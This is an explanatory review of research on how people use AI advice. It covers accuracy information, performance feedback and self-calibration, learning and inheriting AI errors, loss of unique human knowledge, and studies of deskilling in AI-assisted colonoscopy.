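In the July 2026 experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with recommendations from an AI. About half read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most humans, and that it used only the photograph. With every recommendation, they also read that the AI correctly identified about 83% of people over 21 and about 70% of people under 21. The others saw only the recommendations. Everyone judged 160 photographs without learning the correct answers, then estimated how often the AI had been right.

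| Recommendations | Actually right | Average estimate with accuracy information | Average estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 68% | 67% |
| "More likely over 21" | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| "More likely under 21" | 80% | 62% | 58% |

The information reliably improved estimates only for the "over 21" recommendations, and it made almost no difference to how people used the advice. Both groups left their first judgment unchanged 78.6% of the time. Their final judgments were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 76% they could have reached by following the AI.

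One reason is that participants learned very little. People who had read that the AI was right 76% of the time still put its accuracy at 68% on average. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate gave its advice only slightly more weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight was 0.34, and it was about 0.03 higher for every 10 percentage points of believed accuracy. An improvement of six points in people's estimates would therefore be expected to raise the weight by only 0.02, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

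The figures shown with each recommendation also measured how often the AI recognises people in that age group, when participants needed to know how often the recommendation is right. "More likely over 21" is right 73% of the time, but the message gave 83%, the share of people over 21 whom the AI recognises. For "more likely under 21", the useful figure is 80%, but the message gave 70%. A participant who confused the two measures would have trusted the less reliable recommendation more. Participants couldn't have worked out the right figures from the message alone, because they didn't know that half the people in the photographs were over 21.

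However, this can't fully explain the result. The researchers report that in a pilot study, they gave participants the accuracy of each recommendation and still saw no difference between the groups. A screenshot in the paper's appendix, possibly from that pilot, shows a message with the more useful figures.

People may also have used a rule that takes little account of the AI's accuracy. Kovach and colleagues found that one such rule, called weighted inertial updating, fitted the combined data better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, people who lean towards the recommended answer keep their estimate, and people who lean the other way move theirs part of the way to 50%. The table compares the fitted rule with Bayes' rule when the AI recommends "more likely over 21".

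| First estimate that the person is over 21 | After weighted inertial updating | After Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 54% |
| 70% | 70% | 87% |

The Bayesian figures assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. Since both judged the same photograph, the figures are probably somewhat too high. But the comparison suggests why accuracy information had so little effect. If people treat a recommendation only as a reason to be less sure of the opposite answer, a figure such as 76% doesn't tell them how much to adjust their confidence.

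Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know more than the AI's overall accuracy. For example, they may need to know how informative it is on a particular kind of case, or how much its judgment overlaps with their own. Spitzer and colleagues' accuracy charts showed how informative the AI was on particular kinds of cases, but they didn't reliably improve decisions without the data charts.

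Accuracy figures can still matter when people's expectations are badly wrong. The uninformed participants' average estimate was only nine points too low, so there was little to correct. A doctor who believes a program is right for 95% of patients may react much more strongly to learning that the true figure is 60%. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and others in which an AI's stated accuracy affected people's decisions and trust.

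### Too much information and misleading patterns

Information about data takes time to read. Spitzer and colleagues reduced the ten features in their dataset to four to avoid overloading participants, but the accuracy charts still increased mental effort. A hospital record may have hundreds of fields. A doctor interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) was curious about training data but called such information a luxury that takes time. The doctor was also interested in seeing cases similar to the current one. A program could save time by showing a warning only when it matters, such as when a patient is older than 99% of the patients in its training data.

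Accurate data can also lead people to false conclusions. Suppose a chart shows that patients who receive a visiting nurse return to hospital more often than others. The likely reason is that doctors send nurses to the patients they worry about most, but a new doctor could conclude that the visits do no good. To correct this mistake, the chart would also need to compare patients who were equally ill.

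Users may also count the same fact twice, as the lenders in Bauer and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. A doctor who sees that very old patients often return may raise the program's estimate for a 96-year-old, even though the estimate already reflects the patient's age. Kovach and colleagues report that the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also neglected the overlap between their own information and the AI's prediction. Designers who show statistical context should therefore say whether the AI has already used those facts.

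### Language models

Giving users this information about a language model is much harder. Spitzer and colleagues designed their method for structured data and warn that it may not suit text or images. A program can compare a patient's age with the ages in its training data, but there is no single scale for measuring how unusual a question written in ordinary language is. Many developers also don't disclose their language models' training data. Even a complete list would be too long to read, and a short summary such as "web pages, books and computer code" wouldn't tell a doctor whether the training data included reliable information about a rare drug.

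Training data attribution estimates how an output would change if particular examples were removed from the training data. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) identifies developers as the method's main audience and finding the causes of errors as its main use. A developer can remove a bad example and retrain the system, but a doctor who sees the same example still has to decide whether the system's answer is right.

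A hospital can more easily tell its doctors which documents the language model received along with a question. If the documents didn't include this month's drug guideline, a doctor would know to check the dose herself. The hospital can also test the system on its own past questions and report its accuracy separately for doses, diagnoses and discharge plans. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the system.

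## Feedback that compares the user's performance with the AI's

To decide whether to follow an AI's advice, users need to know how accurate they are themselves as well as how accurate the AI is. Suppose the readmission program is right about 60% of patients who live alone. The doctor should override it for these patients if she is right about 90% of them, but not if she is right about only half. Holstein and Satzger propose teaching users this comparison through performance feedback.

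### What choosing by type of case can gain

Suppose the doctor writes down her own prediction for each of 100 patients before she sees the program's. The hospital later checks both sets of predictions against what happened.

| Patients | Number | Program right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Others | 80 | 68 | 52 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 70 |

She judges 80 patients correctly if she always follows the program and 70 if she never does. If she decides for herself about patients who live alone and follows the program for everyone else, she judges 86 correctly (18 + 68). A report that gave only the totals would persuade her to follow the program every time, and she would judge six fewer patients correctly than if she had divided the cases this way.

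The hospital can break the figures down this way only if it records who lives alone, and the program's data have no field for that. This will be a common problem, because a user often does better than an AI by knowing something that isn't in the data, and a report built from the same data can't show where she has the advantage.

### Why people misjudge their own side of the comparison

Most users have no record of their own accuracy and rely on how sure they feel. In a small study for *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) found no statistically reliable link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) examined ten images from a public dataset that records people's confidence in their answers. People were equally accurate on some images but had very different levels of confidence from one image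 to another. Confidence also varied widely between people looking at the same image. Some of this variation between people may be justified, since someone who knows dogs should be surer about a picture of a dog.

Misjudging difficulty leads to poor delegation. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2022 delegation study by Fügener and others, in which perceived difficulty differed from actual difficulty. Suppose the doctor finds patients who live alone the hardest to judge because their circumstances are complicated, so she leaves them to the program and decides about the others herself. She would be right about only 64 patients (12 + 52), fewer than if she had never used the program.

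*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves use AI advice less. The study drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate their performance, partly because they lack the skill to recognise their mistakes. In it, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

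| Estimate of own score | Correct final answers | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance, but underreliance could also produce the overestimates. The AI was more accurate than the average participant, so ignoring it tended to lower a person's score. Someone who guesses "four out of six" is accurate after four correct answers but counts as overestimating after three. People who overestimated themselves would therefore rely on the AI somewhat less than others even if self-assessment had no effect on reliance.

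About half of the participants then worked through a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. People who had overestimated themselves went from 46% correct to 51%, which could be chance. People who had underestimated themselves dropped from 73% correct to 55%.

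The researchers suggest that the underestimators became overconfident or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. Luck explains the result at least as well, because many people who score unexpectedly well on six questions have been lucky and would probably do worse on the next six even without a tutorial. Large errors in self-assessment would also tend to shrink on their own. Across all participants, accuracy on the last six questions did not differ significantly between those who had the tutorial and those who didn't.

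### Calibrating self-confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that a person is right about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of. A common measure of miscalibration sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose the doctor is 90% sure about ten patients and right about seven of them, and 60% sure about ten others and right about six. The gaps between her confidence and her accuracy are 20 points and zero, which average to a calibration error of 10 points.

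A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that her confidence is useful. If she felt 70% sure about every patient and was right about 70% of them, her error would be zero, but she couldn't use her confidence to choose which patients to decide about herself. To do that, she needs to be surer about the patients she judges well than about the ones she judges badly.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three studies in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first, with 94 people, participants' calibration error correlated with both underreliance on the AI (0.40) and overreliance (0.34). Some of this may reflect ability, because the overreliance measure also counted cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

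The second study tested three ways of improving calibration on 241 people, who worked without AI. One group had to consider the opposite, by saying why their prediction might be wrong before they stated their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third practised on 20 cases and got feedback. After each case they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a summary with a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both reduced calibration error compared with a control group, but betting did not. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding than the other methods.

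The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Asking users whether they know their limits is therefore a poor way to find out who needs feedback.

In the third study, 57 people had the feedback session before working with an AI and 60 did not. The AI was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Feedback reduced underreliance but not overreliance, and people who received it made more accurate final decisions. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence reflected whether it was right, but caused extra errors when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

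Most of the improvement seems to have come from better judgement before any advice. People who had received feedback were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, and the advice didn't raise their accuracy significantly. They had also practised on 20 cases with correct answers, while the others had seen only demonstration cases, so they may have learned more about incomes. Ma and colleagues reasonably think the sessions could serve as training, but we can't tell from the study whether people improved because they understood the task better or because they understood themselves better.

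### Estimating the user's chance of being right

A designer can also have a program estimate the user's accuracy. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma and colleagues did this for the same income task, using five facts about each person. The user first predicts 20 incomes. The program fits simple rules to these answers, such as "over 40 and a manager means a high income", and the user corrects any rule that doesn't match how they decide. To estimate the user's accuracy on a new case, the program finds the ten most similar past cases with known outcomes, applies the user's rules to each and checks how often the rules are right.

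Less similar cases count for less. Each past case gets a weight w = 2/(2 + d), where d is its distance from the new case, and

user's estimated chance = average of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5]

The result is 1 if the user's rules would have been right and 0 if not. If the rules are right on eight of ten identical cases (distance 0), the estimate is 0.80. If all ten cases are at a distance of 2, each weight is 0.5 and the estimate drops to 0.65, closer to chance. The program then compares this estimate with the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated in this experiment.

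In a test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the correct one 76.4% of the time. A simpler method, which picked the AI whenever the AI's confidence exceeded 70%, was correct 66.7% of the time.

The main experiment had 293 participants and tested three ways of using the estimates. The first design showed users both estimates. In the second, users answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, but only when they seemed more likely than the AI to be right. The third hid the AI's recommendation in those cases and showed only an explanation.

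| Help | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| User answers first when likely to be better | 76.7% |
| Recommendation hidden when user likely to be better | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so all three designs did better than either party alone. But asking the user to answer first was the only design that did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, by 4.7 percentage points, or about one decision in 20. When the system displayed both estimates, 14 of the 59 people doubted that it could judge their ability, and 15 ignored the estimates.

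Holding back the AI's answer can improve decisions without teaching the user anything about their own strengths, so the benefit may disappear when the feature is removed. The method also can't detect an advantage that comes from information outside the data. If the data doesn't record who lives alone, for example, the method can't show that the doctor is better at judging those patients.

### Late, missing and selective outcomes

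All performance feedback depends on knowing the outcome. The doctor's hospital waits a month to learn whether a patient has stayed well, but it may learn of a readmission the next day. If it reports results as they arrive, every result in the first week will be a readmission, so every "low risk" prediction with a result will look wrong and every "high risk" one will look right. The hospital can avoid this by reporting on a group of patients only after the month is over for all of them.

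Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. If a loan officer refuses an applicant, for example, no one learns whether that applicant would have repaid. This distorts comparisons between the officer and an AI. If they disagree about 40 applicants and the officer's decision stands each time, repayment can be observed only for the applicants the officer approved.

| AI's advice | Officer's decision | Would repay | Would default | Bank learns the outcome |
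|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | 16 | 4 | No |

On the outcomes the bank can see, the officer was right 15 times and the AI five times. Over all 40 applicants, the AI was right 21 times and the officer 19. An accurate report of the visible outcomes would therefore convince her that she is right three times as often as the AI, when the AI is slightly more accurate overall. If she followed all of the AI's recommendations to refuse a loan, she would also never see that any of them were wrong.

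More feedback of the same kind won't correct this error. The bank could approve a small random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse, accepting some extra defaults in exchange for the information. A hospital can't experiment like this with dangerous discharges, but it could ask other doctors to review a sample of cases without showing them the program's advice.

Steyvers and Kumar suggest that seeing only some outcomes may help explain algorithm aversion. People who see an AI's errors but not the results of their own choices may correctly lower their opinion of the AI without noticing that they would have done no better.

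### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether users who don't learn how accurate an AI is judge it by how often it agrees with them. In the first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their date again. The first 20 were cases where most people confidently gave the same answer, though that answer was wrong in six. Each participant saw one of three AIs, all of which were right on 14 of the 20 cases, and nobody learned the correct answers.

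The AIs differed only in how often they gave the usual answer. The table shows what this meant for a typical participant.

| Cases of agreement | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 14 of 20 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| 20 of 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The AI that always agreed with the person made all the same mistakes. The AI that agreed least was right in all six cases where the person was wrong, so someone who always knew when to follow it could have scored 20. But participants considered the most agreeable AI more accurate, competent and reliable. On ten further cases, where all three AIs gave the same advice, people who had seen the most agreeable AI followed the advice more than people who had seen the least agreeable one, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

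Judging an AI by how often it agrees with the user is reasonable if its errors are unrelated to the user's. A person who is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions would then agree with a 90% accurate AI 66% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 54% of the time. But this 30-point difference in accuracy changes agreement by only 12 points, so a moderate number of shared errors can make the less accurate AI agree with the user more often. Shared errors are likely when an AI has learned from decisions made by people with the same training and blind spots as the user.

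In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The stated accuracy then affected how much people relied on the AI, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant effect.

Participants could have learned something about their own accuracy by combining the two figures. If an AI is right on 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the user on ten, it can be wrong in at most four of those disagreements, so the user must have been wrong at least six times. Lu and Yin suggest that some participants may have reasoned this way, because people who had often disagreed with the 80% accurate AI seemed to rely on it slightly more than people who had usually agreed with it. That difference could be due to chance.

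### Designing the comparison

Feedback after each case shows users what they got wrong, but they may remember only the latest results. A summary shows the overall pattern but leaves out the individual cases. For these reasons, Ma and colleagues combined the two in their 2024 feedback sessions, so their studies don't show which part helped. People adjust their beliefs slowly after single outcomes, so anyone who handles many cases probably needs summaries.

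Showing people running totals of their own results and the AI's may do little to change how often they follow its advice. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, an AI suggested a quantity after they had chosen their own. One group also saw their running profit next to what the AI's orders would have earned. This group trusted the AI more, but followed it in 48.2% of rounds, compared with 45.2% for people who saw only its suggestions, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers recruited this group four months later than the others.

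Only 52 of 609 participants earned more than the AI, so most would have gained by following it more. But the comparison on the screen understated the AI's advantage, because participants' own profits included the days when they had taken its suggestion. A fair comparison uses the answer the user gave before seeing the advice. Demand also varied randomly, so a good order could lose money on a particular day, which would have made immediate feedback on single days even harder to interpret than the running total.

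None of these experiments directly compared feedback on the user alone with feedback on both the user and the AI, or immediate feedback with delayed feedback, and each took place in a single sitting. The arithmetic supports giving the doctor a periodic report that shows her own first answers and the program's side by side for each type of patient.

Such a report can still mislead if its cases are unrepresentative. In the tutorial by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong on two of the four questions, but on only a third of the other questions. Someone who took the tutorial as a fair sample would have underrated the AI. Hospitals face the same risk if they build feedback from memorable failures or cases that drew complaints.

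Small samples are harder to avoid, because dividing cases into types leaves fewer of each. Suppose the doctor really is right about 90% of patients who live alone and the program about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. After five such patients, the chance that the program's record will be at least as good as hers is about 21%. After 20, it is about 2%. A report should give the number of patients behind each percentage and leave out comparisons based on only a few.

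## What repeated advice does to the user's own knowledge and skill

The doctor's own accuracy changes while she uses the readmission program. She may learn from its recommendations or pick up its mistakes. She may also lose knowledge that the program never had, or get worse at something she no longer practises. Researchers can't tell from her results with the program which of these has happened, so they have to test people's judgement without the AI's help.

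### Learning from advice

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn about a task from an AI that helps them with it. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first and third without help and got some form of help with the second, so an improvement from the first to the third could show learning.

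A simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right provided the help. In the first experiment, it gave a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, participants answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. For comparison, every participant also answered some questions without the assistant, then learned whether they were right, with or without an explanation.

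The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement people achieved:

improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% gets a value of 0.5, because they have closed half the gap to a perfect score. If someone's score falls, the researchers divide the change by the first score instead of by that gap.

| Help from the assistant | Improvement with this help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, if told only right or wrong | Afterwards, if told right or wrong and why |
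|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it. But only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than hearing "right" or "wrong" did, and a replication found the same. Gajos and Mamykina think people who already have an answer don't need to work through the reasons for it.

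In the second experiment, people answered first and then read the same explanation, either from the assistant or as feedback. Puzzlingly, they learned from it only when it came as feedback. One possible reason is that feedback told them whether they had been wrong, while the assistant's recommendation was a suggestion they could reject.

Gajos and Mamykina did not compare the assistant's three kinds of help in a single experiment. When there was no recommendation, the screen drew attention to the explanation; when there was one, it drew attention to the recommended answer. The first experiment typically took six minutes, and none of the three experiments tested what people remembered later. An explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" leaves only one easy step to the answer, whereas an explanation of a loan decision may leave several hard ones. Even with these easy explanations,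 people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than others (0.39 compared with 0.26).

Recommendations sometimes teach people without any explanation. In the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had seen only the AI's correct answers later did better on their own than people who had received no help. A picture labelled "Art Deco" gives people an example of the style, but learning that one meal has more fat doesn't show them which ingredient is responsible.

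### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Most explanations justify the AI's answer without addressing what the user would have thought. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried predicting the answer a person would probably give and explaining how the AI's choice differed from it. For example, the readmission program might flag a man whose operation went perfectly. An ordinary explanation would list his three earlier admissions, while a contrastive one would add that a successful operation may suggest a low risk but the earlier admissions matter more.

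In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide on their own more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. But the method depends on predicting the user's answer well. If the prediction is wrong, an experienced doctor who already knows that earlier admissions matter would have to read a correction of a mistake she hadn't made. And if the AI is wrong and the user is right, a contrastive explanation gives the user reasons to abandon a correct belief.

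### Mistakes that remain after the AI is gone

People can learn an AI's mistakes as well as its knowledge. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Some participants had help from a simulated AI that was wrong about only one kind of sample. Under the first rule, it called samples with 40% dark cells positive.

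In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in either order. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | Errors in the first part | Errors in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: with the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
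| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: with the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making the same mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. Those who first practised alone showed that they could do the task, but they made about five times as many errors on the samples the AI got wrong once they saw its advice. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing was often not enough to protect them.

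Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to return to looking carefully, or they may have learned the AI's way of classifying samples. The second is plausible because a simple rule fits all of this AI's answers: a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. The third experiment also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions didn't cover. People who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't yet used it. Careful looking can't settle such cases, so inattention doesn't easily explain the difference.

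The disease was fictional, and participants had learned the correct rule only minutes earlier. A doctor with 20 years of experience may be harder to mislead about a disease she knows, but she could still adopt an error about a new treatment or a rare condition, where she has little experience.

Warnings about AI error help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people who read that an AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes and to learn them than people who read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased also helped, but people who received it still made more errors than people who had worked without an AI.

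### Small biases that grow

The AI in the tissue experiments had a large, fixed error. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) started instead with a small human bias. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

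The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network will match the most answers by choosing "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training one network on such random answers and another on accurate answers with the same small bias. The first chose "sad" for everything, while the second was off by only three percentage points.

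Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "more sad" among their first answers was 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no reliable change.

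Part of this effect came from the network's stronger bias and part from the label "AI". When the researchers told people that the network's answers came from a person, their own bias still grew, but only to 55.3%. It grew to 54.6% when people saw human answers labelled as an AI's.

People can pick up an AI's accuracy in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the share of moving dots that were going right, again before seeing the AI's answer. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. With an AI that overestimated the share by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally large effects. People who have absorbed an AI's bias may therefore not know they need to correct for it.

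These two experiments tested people's own judgement while they were still working with the AI, so they can't show how long the change lasts, but they do show that answering first doesn't keep people's judgement independent. Participants in the nutrition experiment also answered first and learned nothing measurable, but they saw the assistant's advice on each fact only once. Advice at work is closer to the face-judging task, where people made the same kind of decision hundreds of times and the network's errors were mostly in the same direction.

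### Losing what only people knew

AI advice can improve each person's judgement while reducing what the group knows. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) examines "unique human knowledge", which is what people know and the AI doesn't. In the experiments, people who received AI advice became more accurate, but their answers grew increasingly similar and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on these experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

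For example, suppose five doctors each judge the same 100 patients, and the hospital goes with the majority. Each doctor alone judges 70% of patients correctly, the AI judges 80% correctly, and their errors are all independent. The table shows the expected results if the doctors ignore the AI, follow it on a random half of the patients, or always follow it.

| How the doctors use the AI | Patients each doctor gets right | Patients the majority gets right | AI errors the majority corrects |
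|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70 | 84 | 17 of 20 |
| Follow it half the time | 75 | 83 | 5 of 20 |
| Always follow it | 80 | 80 | 0 of 20 |

As doctors follow the AI more, each doctor's decisions get better, but their majority decision gets slightly worse. By the time each doctor follows the AI half the time, the majority has already lost most of its ability to correct the AI's errors.

The hospital could do better by having the five doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer. If the hospital then counts the AI's answer as two votes, the combined decision is right for 88 patients. The AI is more accurate than any single doctor, but five doctors who make different mistakes can still correct it.

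Real doctors share textbooks and training, so their errors overlap and voting helps less than in this example. But there is some evidence that people's knowledge complements an AI's. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which people often knew the right diagnosis when AI systems failed. Adding even one AI to a group of human diagnosticians, or one person to a group of AIs, substantially improved the results.

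Many hospitals ask for second opinions. If both doctors have seen the same AI recommendation, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. The same is true if they decide without the AI but have both learned to judge patients as it does.

### Losing a skill

People can also get worse at a task because the AI does part of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

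*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

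The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The result was similar after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been busier. The researchers also didn't know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had come for an examination, so it is hard to check whether the two groups were alike.

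The detection rate with the AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, this suggests that the later patients had fewer of them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance had dropped. Earlier trials may then have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who already depended on it. The data fit either explanation. The largest fall was also at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate tends to fall on its own.

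Even if the fall is real, it may reflect attention more than skill. Doctors with an average of 27 years of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI, and cite an experiment by Troya and others in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping. Someone used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly when no marker will appear.

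In a letter responding to the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this "skill reallocation". When an AI reliably finds growths, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. That may be a good trade while the AI is on, but it does little for a patient whose adenoma is missed when the AI is off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors, responding to this and other letters, described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

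A Norwegian trial from June 2026 did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

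| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed reliably from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors' raw rate was still higher than at the start, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of this group's 476 examinations in the last phase.

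The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a small improvement, but also with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI didn't measurably help these doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study an average of 17 months longer, and what they learned from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

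Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention might therefore disappear once doctors get used to working alone again. If so, doctors at a hospital that gives up its AI permanently would recover, but doctors whose AI fails for an afternoon would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

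Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the AI's introduction, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An editorial about that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is a reasonable concern in medicine, but nobody has firmly established that it happens.

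### When it helps to think like the AI

A user's mental model can come to match the AI's reasoning, and whether this helps depends on which cases she changes her mind about. Holstein and Satzger warn against it, but it helped people who estimated moving dots with an accurate AI.

In the earlier example, the doctor correctly judged 18 of the 20 patients who lived alone, and the program correctly judged 12. Of the other 80 patients, she correctly judged 52 and the program 68. If she learns to judge those 80 as well as the program does but keeps her own judgement about patients who live alone, she will correctly judge 86 of the 100 patients without any help. If she learns to judge every patient exactly as the program does, she will correctly judge 80.

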